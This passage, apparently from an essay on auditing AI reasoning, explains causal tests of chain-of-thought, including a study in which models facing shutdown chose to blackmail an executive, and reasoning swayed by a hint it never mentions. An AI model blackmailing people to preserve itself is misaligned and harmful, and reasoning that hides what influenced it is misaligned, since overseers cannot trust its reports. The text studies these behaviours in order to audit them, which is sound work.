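An auditor can test the model's stated reasoning, rather than trust it, by changing it and seeing whether the answer changes. Redundancy complicates this test too. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied a fictional scenario in which an AI system learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail. The researchers took 20 blackmail responses from each of four models, cut off the reasoning before each sentence in turn, and had the model continue 100 times from each cut.

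The model often restated the deleted idea later in different words, so removing one copy did not remove the idea. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer reappeared, and called the number of attempts its resilience. They then measured each sentence's effect using only continuations in which its content never returned.

With ordinary resampling, all types of sentence looked about equally important, but once the content was fully absent, sentences that formed a plan looked more important than the rest. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts and had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. One weakness is that the continuations in which an idea never returns may differ in other ways. The model may already have been heading toward a different decision, which would make the idea look more important than it was.

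Zhao and colleagues tested each step of mathematical reasoning by altering its numbers, once with the earlier steps intact and once after altering the numbers in those steps too. A step that only repeats an earlier result should have no effect in the first test but a large one in the second. The second test creates a Halpern–Pearl contingency. The score averages the sizes of the two effects, so a redundant step still gets credit.

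Even so, over 30% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a large open-weight model, scored almost zero. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative. But the question remains when the written steps are altered, and a capable model may be able to work out the answer from it alone. The second copy would then be the model's unwritten calculation. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit in its own test, which removes steps one at a time. If a model reaches its answer by several routes, its reasoning would look decorative.

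Transplanting reasoning from one prompt to another is more promising for an audit. Macar and colleagues took a model's reasoning that had been influenced by a hint but never mentioned it. They moved the opening sentences into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue. Across 40 questions, the model gave the hinted answer more often as they moved more sentences, so the hint had influenced the reasoning gradually.

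An auditor could test a safety line the same way, by collecting reasoning the model wrote with the line in the prompt, then deleting the line but keeping the reasoning. If refusals stayed above the default rate, the line must have influenced the reasoning. This would work only on requests that the model doesn't already refuse reliably by default, because otherwise refusals would stay high whatever reasoning the auditor transplanted.

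### What to state for each null result

If an audit report includes only "the instruction had no effect", it leaves out most of what a reader needs to know. The table uses the original test of the refusal line to show what the report could include instead.

| What to state | The refusal line |
|---|---|
| Setting | Exact wording and position of the line, the rest of the prompt, and the model version |
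| Coverage | All requests were of type X, so the line was relevant |
| Default behaviour | 196 of 200 refused without the line |
| Behaviour with the line | 200 of 200 refused, so the failure rate could still be up to 1.5% |
| Estimated effect | 2 points fewer failures (95% interval: 0.2 points more to 5.0 points fewer) |
| Power | About a 15% chance of detecting even a perfect line |
| Conditions tested | Only requests on which the default agrees with the line |
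| Scoring | Who or what decided whether a response was a refusal, and how often a second judge agreed |
| Conclusion | Not irrelevant; the test can't tell whether the line is redundant or ignored |

When Rhodes and Singer had three AI judges score the same responses, one model's compliance score varied by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the ranking of the models barely changed. Having the same judge score responses produced with and without the instruction may cancel some of this error, but Rhodes and Singer had too few responses to confirm that differences between the two conditions are stable. An auditor should therefore have a second judge score both conditions.

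The conclusion can change once the auditor tests borderline requests, which the model refuses about half the time without the line. If adding the line raises refusals on these requests from 50% to 98%, the report can say that the line is redundant on the original requests but that the model follows it on borderline ones. If refusals stay near 50% and the interval excludes any effect large enough to matter, the report can say that the model ignored the line on those requests.
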